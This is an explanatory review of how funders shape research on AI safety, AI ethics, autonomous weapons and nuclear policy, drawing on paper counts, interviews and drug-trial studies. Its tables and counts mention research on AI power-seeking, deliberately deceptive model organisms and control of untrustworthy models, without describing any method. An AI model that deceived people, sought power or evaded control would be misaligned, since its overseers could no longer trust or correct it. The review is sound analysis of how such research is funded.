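The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists who would testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, began funding academics when public opinion turned against them and new laws seemed likely.

The closest parallel between tobacco and technology funding is that funders can change the research agenda. American tobacco companies set up a research council in 1954, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good, but lawyers often chose the projects and refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council preferred basic research on cancer, or studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet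 birds. A technology company could similarly pay for mathematical work on fairness but never for research on whether it should sell a product at all.

The comparison is much weaker on intent. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives. No comparable documents exist for technology companies' grants to universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies mean to influence academics. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those concerned research by Google's own staff. Technology companies also have an obvious commercial use for most of the AI research they fund, whereas tobacco companies had little use for studies of pet birds except as a defence.

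Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. But AI researchers are in a worse position than tobacco researchers in one respect, because scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, while many studies of commercial AI need data or access that only the company can give.

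The two researchers also say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers could not see how funding might affect research. This choice may have made readers more attentive, but it adds nothing to the evidence. Mohamed Abdalla discloses a past internship at Google and funding from several Canadian sources, including an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

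Their data are now history. They stop in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and do not cover philanthropic money at all.

### From professors to papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. Of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, about 10% acknowledged company money. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. A German state ministry and the VW Foundation supported the study.

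This 10% is compatible with the 52% of professors. A professor who won one Google award and then wrote 40 papers with public grants counts as company-funded in the earlier study, but probably none of those papers would count in the later one. The 10% is also a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing power or model access. A company's own employees may not acknowledge their salaries as funding, which makes their papers look unfunded.

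Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers drew on only a modestly narrower range of subjects than other papers. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. They also leaned more towards linguistics, and papers with public or non-profit money more towards theory. These categories are too broad to show whether company money steered anyone away from a sensitive topic.

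### What companies and universities leave unstudied

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics directly. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided joint papers by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

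Counted this way, the companies produced fewer papers on generative AI than the universities (1,527 against 3,578), but their papers had more citations (119,845 against 78,858). Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

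Citation totals can depend on very few papers. The data omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, whose roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to 30,700. Researchers also cite a company's paper because they use its method or model. Those citations show that the company matters to the field, but not that its money changed the researchers' conclusions.

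To find research on what happens once the public is using AI, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords on subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. The researchers call this severe neglect by the companies and blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk.

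Company funding alone is a poor explanation for such a small gap. If the companies had covered these subjects as often as the universities did, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67. Of the university papers, 94% did not match the keywords either. Academics may lack data on how people use commercial AI, or may find other questions more interesting. The keywords could also have missed relevant papers.

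But some university researchers take company money, so the universities are not a clean comparison group. Suppose half the university papers came from such researchers and only 4% of those covered the high-stakes subjects. The other half would have to reach 8% to produce the 6% average, and the true gap would be twice as large as it looks. Strauss and colleagues did not record the academics' funding, so this remains possible.

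Company interests could explain the counts for individual subjects better than they explain the total. University papers covered misinformation more often than company papers did (1.5% against 0.5%), but covered hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies less often (0.8% against 1.6%). Customers notice when a model makes things up, so a company gains from fixing that, whereas most of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. But the company figures come from just eight papers on misinformation and 24 on accuracy.

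The percentages also need careful reading because they are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which were not meant to be about governance. For example, only 18% of the papers that matched the finance keywords were safety or reliability research. Overall, 16% of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study. Pierre Omidyar also helped pay for the 2017 fund for research on AI ethics, so the conclusion that companies neglect present harms matches at least one funder's known interests. Funders could have chosen researchers who already held this view, and the match does not make the counts wrong.

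### Topics that companies have reason to avoid

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify the kinds of safety research that AI companies would neglect if left to themselves. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of 11 categories.

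| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
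| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

Because companies keep some research secret, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory position and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Model organisms do badly because a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, give regulators a reason to act and create evidence that it knew about a danger. The researchers expected work on model organisms, safety by design and interactions among several AI systems to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported it.

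This reasoning is sensible, but the paper also contains evidence against relying on it too heavily. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms despite the incentives against them. The search's rules on titles and first authors excluded relevant Google DeepMind work on interacting systems. Faulty code left other relevant papers out of an earlier version of the mapping. With only 80 papers, a few omissions can change the smaller categories completely. The count also stops in mid-2024, so its two zeros are a poor guide to what companies were studying in 2026. The paper does not name a funder.

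If company incentives were the main reason for the gaps, researchers elsewhere should have filled some of them. A much larger count suggests that they mostly had not by 2025, at least at academic conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, three were mainly about model organisms, two about control and 19 about interacting AI systems. Model organisms made up about 0.1% of these safety papers, compared with about 1% of the companies' papers in the earlier mapping. The comparison is rough because company staff wrote some of the conference papers and much safety research never goes to a conference.

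### Whether safety papers displaced ethics papers

Silva's count also bears on the charge that money for research on existential risk pushed out work on present harms. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the ethics share of all accepted papers still grew, from about 4.6% to 6.0%.

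Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics through "political and monetary influence". The counts of published papers support the claim that safety grew much faster. They are also evidence that safety did not push ethics researchers out of conferences, though ethics might have grown faster without the competition. They cannot show what part money played, because the study did not record who funded the papers. A fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics supported the study.

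Few safety papers discussed people whom AI systems already harm. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which put most research on social bias in the ethics group. More tellingly, only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

The safety papers at the main conferences also contained surprisingly little about catastrophe. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of them. Control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risks together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Worry about catastrophe may have motivated many of the other papers, since it can be a reason to study interpretability. But philanthropic money has not filled these conferences with papers on AI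 takeover.

### How the rules change the result

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a company paper. In the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, a work has an asterisk if an AI company published it or more than half its authors work at one. Other counts use different rules. A hypothetical safety paper on a preprint server has an OpenAI employee as first author and four Stanford computer science professors as coauthors. Its acknowledgements thank only a government agency, but one of the professors once won a Google award.

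| Count | Result for this paper |
|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | An OpenAI paper |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not an industry paper |
| Strauss and colleagues | One-fifth OpenAI, four-fifths Stanford |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Publicly funded, if a conference in their sample accepted it |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | One of the four professors has company money |

Each rule is reasonable for its purpose, but the counts measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

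Counts of published papers leave out research that a funder kept from publication, so a topic that a company studied in secret looks the same as one it ignored. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may have held research back for competitive reasons.

### The missing count of weapons research

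No published count appears to link papers on autonomous weapons to their funders. The large counts of AI papers don't have a category for weapons. Silva used 39 subject headings, none of them military, and the keywords that Strauss and colleagues chose don't cover weapons either. Delaney and colleagues mention military systems only as an example of products that need to be very reliable. An older review by Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, sorted 164 papers into six themes, none of them about weapons. Its authors worked for Nokia and IBM. If any of these studies included papers on autonomous weapons, those papers would be counted under headings such as robustness or regulation.

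Two 2024 reviews of the military literature focus on subjects other than funding. *Trust or Bust* started with 629 articles on autonomous weapons and related subjects and analysed 45 of them for the weapons' challenges and opportunities. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* covers topics, countries and organisations, and does not list funders among its aims.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by using the US military's calls for proposals to study its funding of AI research. The calls show what the military wanted to fund, but not what researchers then wrote. Gururaja discloses that military money partly supports his other work.

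Research in other fields shows that the missing link between papers and their funders can be made. *Contemporary Research Trends in Response Robotics* (2021) matches robotics papers from leading institutions to their funders, including 112 papers to the US Office of Naval Research and 75 to DARPA. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) sorts gene-editing papers by subject and compares the subjects across funders, including the US Defense Department, with 341 papers.

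A similar dataset for autonomous weapons would need to include journal articles and think tank reports, where much of the policy debate takes place. Coders who could not see the funder would record each publication's research question, its recommendations and whether it discusses a ban. Other researchers would trace the funding through acknowledgements, annual reports and the disclosure forms of congressional witnesses. They would also record security clearances and access to military data.

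The most useful data would be the date of each author's first defence payment, their earlier publications, and the publications of similar authors without defence money. The dates of calls for proposals would show whether a change of topic followed a ministry's announcement.

The dataset would need about 60 publications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 10% versus 30%. Detecting 10% versus 20% would take about 200 per group, far more than the 45 articles in *Trust or Bust*. Even a dataset that large would omit classified studies and proposals that a ministry turned down. A ministry or foundation could supply the rejected proposals by opening its records of them to researchers.

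## What researchers say about their funders

Interviews can sometimes reveal that a researcher chose not to study a question, which grant records and counts of papers cannot. No one appears to have interviewed analysts of autonomous weapons about their funders for a published study. The closest evidence is about nuclear weapons, a field in which several of the same think tanks take money from the same arms companies.

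### Nuclear policy think tanks

For *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed 13 people who had worked for such institutes or their donors. The European Research Council funded the study, and Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from antinuclear activists and from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons.

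Egeland and Pelopidas drew their sample from a 2017 ranking. They combined the top 40 institutes in each of two categories, which gave them 53, then dropped seven that disclosed too little and one that works on corruption. They searched donor lists and annual reports for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

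The paper reports that all 45 institutes took money from companies, governments or both, though the abstract's wording, "effectively all", is safer. Companies gave to 58%, governments to 91%, and both to 56%, which accounts for only 42 institutes (26 + 41 − 25). The other three may be state institutes with no separate donations to list, since nine of the 45 were part of a government or formally linked to one.

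The government figure is high partly because it covers 39 governments, including every country that belonged to NATO in 2019, so even a small grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts. The figure for companies is more informative, and some of those gifts were large. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 such companies in 2018. The survey could not show whether the money went to people working on nuclear policy.

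The interviews, from 2020 and 2021, were meant to find out how money exerts influence, not how often. Of the nine interviewees who were current or former think tank staff, seven or eight admitted to censoring themselves. The sample wasn't random, since some interviewees suggested others, so it isn't a reliable guide to how common self-censorship is among think tank analysts.

Most often, analysts avoided a topic altogether. One, when asked whether they had ever done this because donors or managers would object, replied, "all the time". Another could discuss capitalism's role in security only within strict limits, because the institute wanted corporate donors. Others adjusted their language or conclusions. One said that having several donors with conflicting interests forced analysts to weaken their arguments until everyone could agree. This somewhat supports the suspicion that an institute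 with many state donors, such as UNIDIR, will be too cautious, although another interviewee thought that having many donors made analysts freer.

Direct censorship was rarer. A senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee said a think tank had closed because its largest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, withdrew its money over critical work. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes a further case as the direct censoring of a report. The study itself describes something milder, in which senior colleagues urged an analyst to write about terrorists instead of government militarism. (The Quincy Institute, which campaigns on this subject, publishes Responsible Statecraft.)

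The four grant managers provide the most striking evidence, because some of them admitted motives that reflect badly on their employers. One, who worked for a nuclear contractor, had little interest in the research and hoped that grants would make recipients hesitate to contradict the company. A former manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding. These managers had no obvious reason to make their employers look bad, whereas analysts who complain about funders may have a grievance.

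In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, an article for general readers, Egeland and Pelopidas say that funders have the most influence through their choice of whom to pay. Analysts who defend deterrence may believe everything they write, but might not have been hired if they believed otherwise. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a report on the defence industry's ties to the Center for a New American Security, told Responsible Statecraft that an institute has little need to censor people if everyone it hires already shares the censor's opinions. Asking researchers about pressure from funders would not detect this kind of selection.

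Think tanks usually say they do not depend on any one donor. RAND and Georgetown's CSET have also said that funders do not control their analysis. Egeland and Pelopidas respond that even a small donation can decide whether a report appears or a colleague keeps a job. But some of their interviewees partly support the think tanks. One, with more than 15 years in leadership positions, said their institute had kept its integrity and had probably lost donors because of it. Another felt free within certain limits, partly because the main funder could not easily withdraw.

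The academic article also suggests that readers should arguably treat institutes that receive large donations from interested parties as public relations operations. Thirteen interviews are too few to support a rule that broad. In their shorter article, Egeland and Pelopidas write that they value and rely on the work of many of these institutes.

### How far this applies to autonomous weapons

An analyst whose institute needs money from Lockheed Martin has the same reason to avoid offending the company when writing about autonomous drones as when writing about missiles. CSIS and RAND were both in the nuclear sample and also work on military AI. CSIS is among the main recipients of contractor money in the Quincy database.

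One nuclear analyst said that all the funders on their topic held broadly the same view and that nobody would pay for work questioning deterrence. Funders of research on autonomous weapons probably disagree with one another more. Many governments have called for these weapons to be prohibited or regulated, and foundations pay for a treaty campaign. An analyst who favours a ban can therefore look for sympathetic donors, though those donors have much less money than the Pentagon.

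Weapons analysts are therefore more likely to share the habit of avoiding sensitive topics than the uniformity of opinion. A researcher could test this by asking them whether they had ever dropped a proposal about prohibition, and what they expected to happen if they submitted it. The answers would be more useful if the sample included both analysts paid by foundations and analysts paid by contractors.

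### Money in the culture of AI safety

The best-known study of how AI safety produces its experts is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues researched at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They examined four channels: online communities and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

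Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In a related project, they asked people who worked on alignment what the work involved. Starting with a funder helps to trace money but is a poor way to find researchers who worked without it, so the study cannot show what share of the field depended on such grants.

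Much of the activity in online communities is unpaid, and people quickly build on one another's posts. Pay matters more when newcomers look for a career. The advice site 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it says could reduce the danger from AI, and Ahmed mentions fellowships, training camps and salaries of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. Students can see which subjects lead to such jobs before they apply for any grant.

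Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause disaster. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has created its own polling organisations, whose statistics reach journalists and policymakers. A donor could therefore pay for an estimate of the danger and then cite it as a reason to give more. This would be harmless if the forecasts were accurate, so it matters whether the donor also pays for forecasts that contradict its views.

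Philanthropic money gives researchers time to write papers and brings AI safety into universities. Ahmed cites a $20 million pool at the US National Science Foundation as an example. She believes money explains much of the field's rise, and says the public would not have noticed its ideas without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies.

Prizes show a funder's agenda most openly, because the funder writes the question. In 2022 Beckstead, then at the FTX Future Fund, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that could inform the fund's basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and he wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Prizes are also a cheap way to direct research, because every entrant works on the funder's question but the funder pays only the winners.

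Ahmed, a critic of the field, used to work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She describes the public release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt. According to the summary of *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, another podcast interview, she sees AI safety as a community propped up by urgency that it reproduces itself. But she also says that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest" and that not all of them identified with effective altruism. She agreed with a friend who did not want to discard everything the community was working on.

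The community's replies have been mixed. On one of its forums, a commenter complained that the paper's introduction was hard to read and its main point difficult to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is more sympathetic to the criticism. It says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. If universities were unwilling to support the work, it needed separate funding, but a researcher inside this separate system still has fewer places to go after a disagreement with a funder.

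### What researchers say they cannot afford

*Studying People to Study AI*, an August 2026 study by Jessica Bo and her colleagues, also addressed funding. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data directly from people. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Fourteen of the interviewees worked or studied at universities, two worked for non-profits and one worked in industry.

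Survey participants rated lack of funding as a barrier to such studies at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Only lack of time scored higher, at 2.6. One interviewee had designed an experiment on how people interact with AI but lost a major grant and could not pay the estimated $300,000 cost. Another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 per paper. A funder can therefore steer a field towards technical work by offering small grants, even if it has no objection to studying people.

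The claim that grant programmes favoured technical alignment work has weaker support. It comes from the paper's closing discussion, not from the survey or interviews, and the only examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British Alignment Project. Both programmes were set up to fund alignment, so they are weak evidence about grants in general. A fair test would cover every large programme in the period, including those run by foundations that support work on present harms. One interviewee who helps to review grants had seen "promising movement" towards research on AI's social effects.

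Other interviewees supported the claim only indirectly. One, who works on governance, said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". Several described pressure from supervisors rather than funders. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to work on social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Someone counting papers by title and abstract might classify that student as a technical researcher and wrongly attribute the choice of topic to a grant.

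Bo and her colleagues all have experience with human-participant research, so they have an interest in more funding for it. They disclose this and add that the people who agreed to interviews were probably already sympathetic to such research. The Canadian government funds the lead author's scholarship.

### Dissent inside effective altruism

The most direct complaints about AI safety funders come from within effective altruism. In January 2023, about ten members of the movement posted a critique of more than 20,000 words to its online forum. Most worked on existential risk, and most lived on short-term grants, or on savings while they applied for new ones. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers.

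They say the movement welcomes shallow criticism, which suggests small technical improvements, but resists deep criticism, which challenges its basic methods or prominent figures. They accept that funders sincerely promise to tolerate dissent, but they do not trust the promise. Their reasons include the kinds of projects that get money, the grantmakers' similar backgrounds and opinions, and the close social ties between donors and leading scholars. They had also seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors were not "value-aligned", which they say means agreeing with the movement's usual set of beliefs.

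Even a small risk of losing a grant can deter a researcher from publishing a criticism. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing will cost them an $80,000 grant. The expected loss is $8,000, and the researcher may gain nothing personally from publishing. If they stay quiet, even a funder that would have renewed the grant never hears the criticism.

The ten critics' best example concerns FTX. In 2022 someone entered a contest for criticism of effective altruism with an essay warning about conflicts of interest, including those created by money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career, and the essay won nothing. FTX collapsed soon afterward. The author's fear is good evidence of how the risk looked to an insider, but the essay's failure to win doesn't show that a funder retaliated, because judges reject essays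 for many reasons. The critics describe their evidence about grants as contextual.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who criticised effective altruism under her own name, gives a similar account in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). By 2021, she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought much of the field's methodology made no sense. She describes the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists) and says that disagreeing with some of their core assumptions became exhausting. Exhaustion can silence critics, as losing a grant can, but having more funders would not necessarily prevent it.

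People who want to halt AI development may struggle to get funding. Ahmed told Overthink that this part of the community is "not particularly well funded", but she gave no figures, and she is not a supporter of a halt who was refused funding herself. Funders may be avoiding these groups to protect their relations with AI companies, or because they think a halt is impossible or harmful. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI, so not all funders are reluctant. Showing that company ties were the reason would require the funders' own records, or proof from applicants of what a grantmaker told them.

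### Funders that pay for disagreement

Open Philanthropy has paid people to challenge its views. In March 2023 it launched a contest for work that might change its opinion of when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and it received 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk, explaining that it remained interested in challenges to its worldview.

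This is real evidence of openness, especially as Open Philanthropy had not paid specifically for the tournament. But a contest about the timing and size of the danger is based on the assumption that AI risk is the right subject, so it is less useful to someone who thinks the money should go to research on autonomous weapons, or that one foundation should not control so much of it. The anonymous critics would probably call much of this shallow criticism, though if an entry led Open Philanthropy to halve its estimate of the risk, it could redirect a great deal of money.

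Writing about FTX, a senior figure at Open Philanthropy also said that the organization tries to be cautious about its power over grantees and so hesitates to push them on most matters. The example given was a major funder urging its grantees to avoid another's money. This restraint protects grantees' freedom, but it may also have left them without a warning about FTX.

Some people in the movement question the funder under their own names. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen wrote that he was sad to hear that Coefficient had closed the team that compared global catastrophic risks. He also asked for more public clarity about the funder's relationship with effective altruism. His polite criticism is consistent with the anonymous critics' claim that the movement tolerates requests for adjustment.

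### The people and pressures that interviews miss

Researchers can report only the influence they notice. Someone who switches from studying autonomous weapons to studying loss of control of AI, after two years with colleagues a funder chose, may sincerely say that the arguments were convincing. In an article on nuclear think tanks, Responsible Statecraft (2021) named "unconscious bias" as one reason why nobody knew how donations had affected the think tanks' work. Researchers may also report influence that didn't exist. For example, an applicant whose proposal was rejected because it was weak may blame politics.

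Differences in willingness to talk also bias interview results. Suppose 20% of analysts censor themselves, and those who do are four times as likely as the others to accept an interview. Half of the interviewees will then report self-censorship (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 for the rest). If they are instead less likely to accept because they are afraid, interviews will understate self-censorship. Anonymity reduces the fear, but it also prevents readers from checking a story with the funder.

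The choice of interviewees can determine what a study finds. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by FAR.AI, notes that everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. That is reasonable for a project about how AI safety researchers think, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of whether funders exclude people who disagree about that risk, because the excluded people would be missing from the sample.

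Egeland and Pelopidas partly avoided this problem by including former staff, some of whom had left because they felt they lacked intellectual freedom. Researchers doing a similar study of AI safety could find former grantees through old staff lists and conference programmes, but they would have much more trouble finding people who wanted to study autonomous weapons, saw no paid posts and took up another career.

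## What experiments and changes in funding show about cause

To show that money changed a researcher's work, one has to estimate what the same person would have written without it. Experimenters can do this by randomly choosing who gets a payment or reads a message. When they can't randomize, they can look for a natural experiment, an event such as a donor's bankruptcy that ends funding for some people but not others for reasons unrelated to their work. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of funding on researchers in AI governance or autonomous weapons, so most of the evidence about cause comes from other fields, especially medicine.

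### Sponsored drug trials

The effects of funding on findings are best documented in trials of drugs and medical devices. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of this research for Cochrane, a network that assesses evidence on health care. The review covers 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked (an invented figure), about 76% of sponsored ones would.

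The plausible range is 1.17 to 1.37 for the first ratio and 1.19 to 1.51 for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could say almost nothing about side effects because only four papers had compared them.

Poor methods do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse than independent ones at randomly assigning treatments or tracking patients, and they were better at blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often. If 90% of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored ones would.

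Selection may explain part of the difference in results. A company may pay for a large trial only when early tests of a drug look promising, so even an honest team would report favorable results more often than average. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, because a better drug should improve both.

Manufacturers also control much of the work in the trials they sponsor. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor.

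Trials funded wholly by industry also favour the sponsor more often than trials funded partly by industry. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 trials with some industry funding, the results favoured the industry's product in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for and 80% of those with mixed funding. The article reports this as odds 2.9 times as high, which sounds like a much bigger gap. Companies may prefer to share the cost of trials in which they have less confidence, so selection could contribute to the difference here too.

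The effect also varies between fields. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites a comparison in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others. There is little reason to expect the ratio for drugs to hold for AI research.

### Sponsors and the choice of subject

Evidence on whether funders influence which topics researchers study covers more industries but is less precise. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviews 36 studies. In 19 of them, researchers compared the topics that different sponsors funded and found that companies preferred work on things they could sell. Seven relied on internal company documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that would help a company in court or with regulators. The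 other ten reported researchers' accounts of their own experience.

This was a scoping review, which maps the studies on a subject without combining their results, so it has no single effect size to compare with the 1.27 for drug trials. Lisa Bero co-wrote both reviews, so they are not fully independent of each other, but anyone can check the studies they cite.

In ten studies of researchers' experience, people with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, according to the University of Sydney (2018). They disagreed about what role industry should play, and their opinions tended to match whether they accepted industry funding. The funding could have influenced their work and opinions, but people already inclined towards that work and those opinions could also have been more likely to accept it.

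*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some analyses that found ties to industry pulled university research towards private needs, and others that found they made no significant difference. It criticises both sets of analyses for relying on surveys, interviews and case studies.

### The price of a change of topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics. He studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

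Myers first needed a measure of how far a scientist would have to move. He used a computer program that compares a call's objectives with the scientist's earlier papers and gives more weight to rare terms that appear in both. In simplified form, the score is:

similarity = sum over shared terms of (weight in the papers × weight in the call ÷ how common the term is)

Suppose "virus" appears in 10% of all documents and "Zika" in 0.1% (invented figures), and both terms are equally prominent in the papers and the call. Sharing "Zika" then adds 100 times as much to the score as sharing "virus".

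Myers then looked at who applied, using data on about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. About one in 1,800 pairings led to an application. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money and when it was closer to their past work. By comparing the two effects, he could calculate how much extra money would make up for a given drop in similarity to a scientist's past work.

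A scientist needed about four times as much money to accept a change of one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which quotes an early version of the paper, puts the increase at $1 million a year. Together, these figures imply a rise from roughly $333,000 to $1.33 million a year.

A standard deviation is also a small change here. In the paper's online appendix, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next would be unusually close to that work, while testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average distance from it. It would take the fourfold increase to move the scientist from the first project to the second. A funder that wanted 20 such scientists to make this change would need another $20 million a year.

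*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that scientists would expect about $4 million to change 30% of their science. To test whether winning a grant changed scientists' work, Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the funder's objectives. Both effects faded after four to five years.

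This is unusually good evidence of influence because the comparison removes most of the differences between winners and losers. It also suggests that a funder must keep paying to keep researchers on a topic. But most of the steering happened before anyone won. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Funders get much more for their money by finding people who already do nearly the right work than by getting others to change topics.

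AI safety funders mostly recruit in this way, but getting people to change subject may cost less in their field than it did among the scientists Myers studied. Those scientists had publication records and laboratories, where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. A governance analyst can change subject without buying equipment, and a graduate with no publications has little earlier work to leave behind. An autonomous weapons specialist with a security clearance and good contacts in a defence ministry is more like Myers's scientists, because the clearance and contacts would be less valuable if the specialist switched to working on loss of control of AI.

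The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in a national survey how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Many AI safety researchers have no permanent post, so a three-year grant may encourage them to take fewer risks than its length suggests. The survey recorded what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do with a real grant.

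### Talk of extinction and concern about present harms

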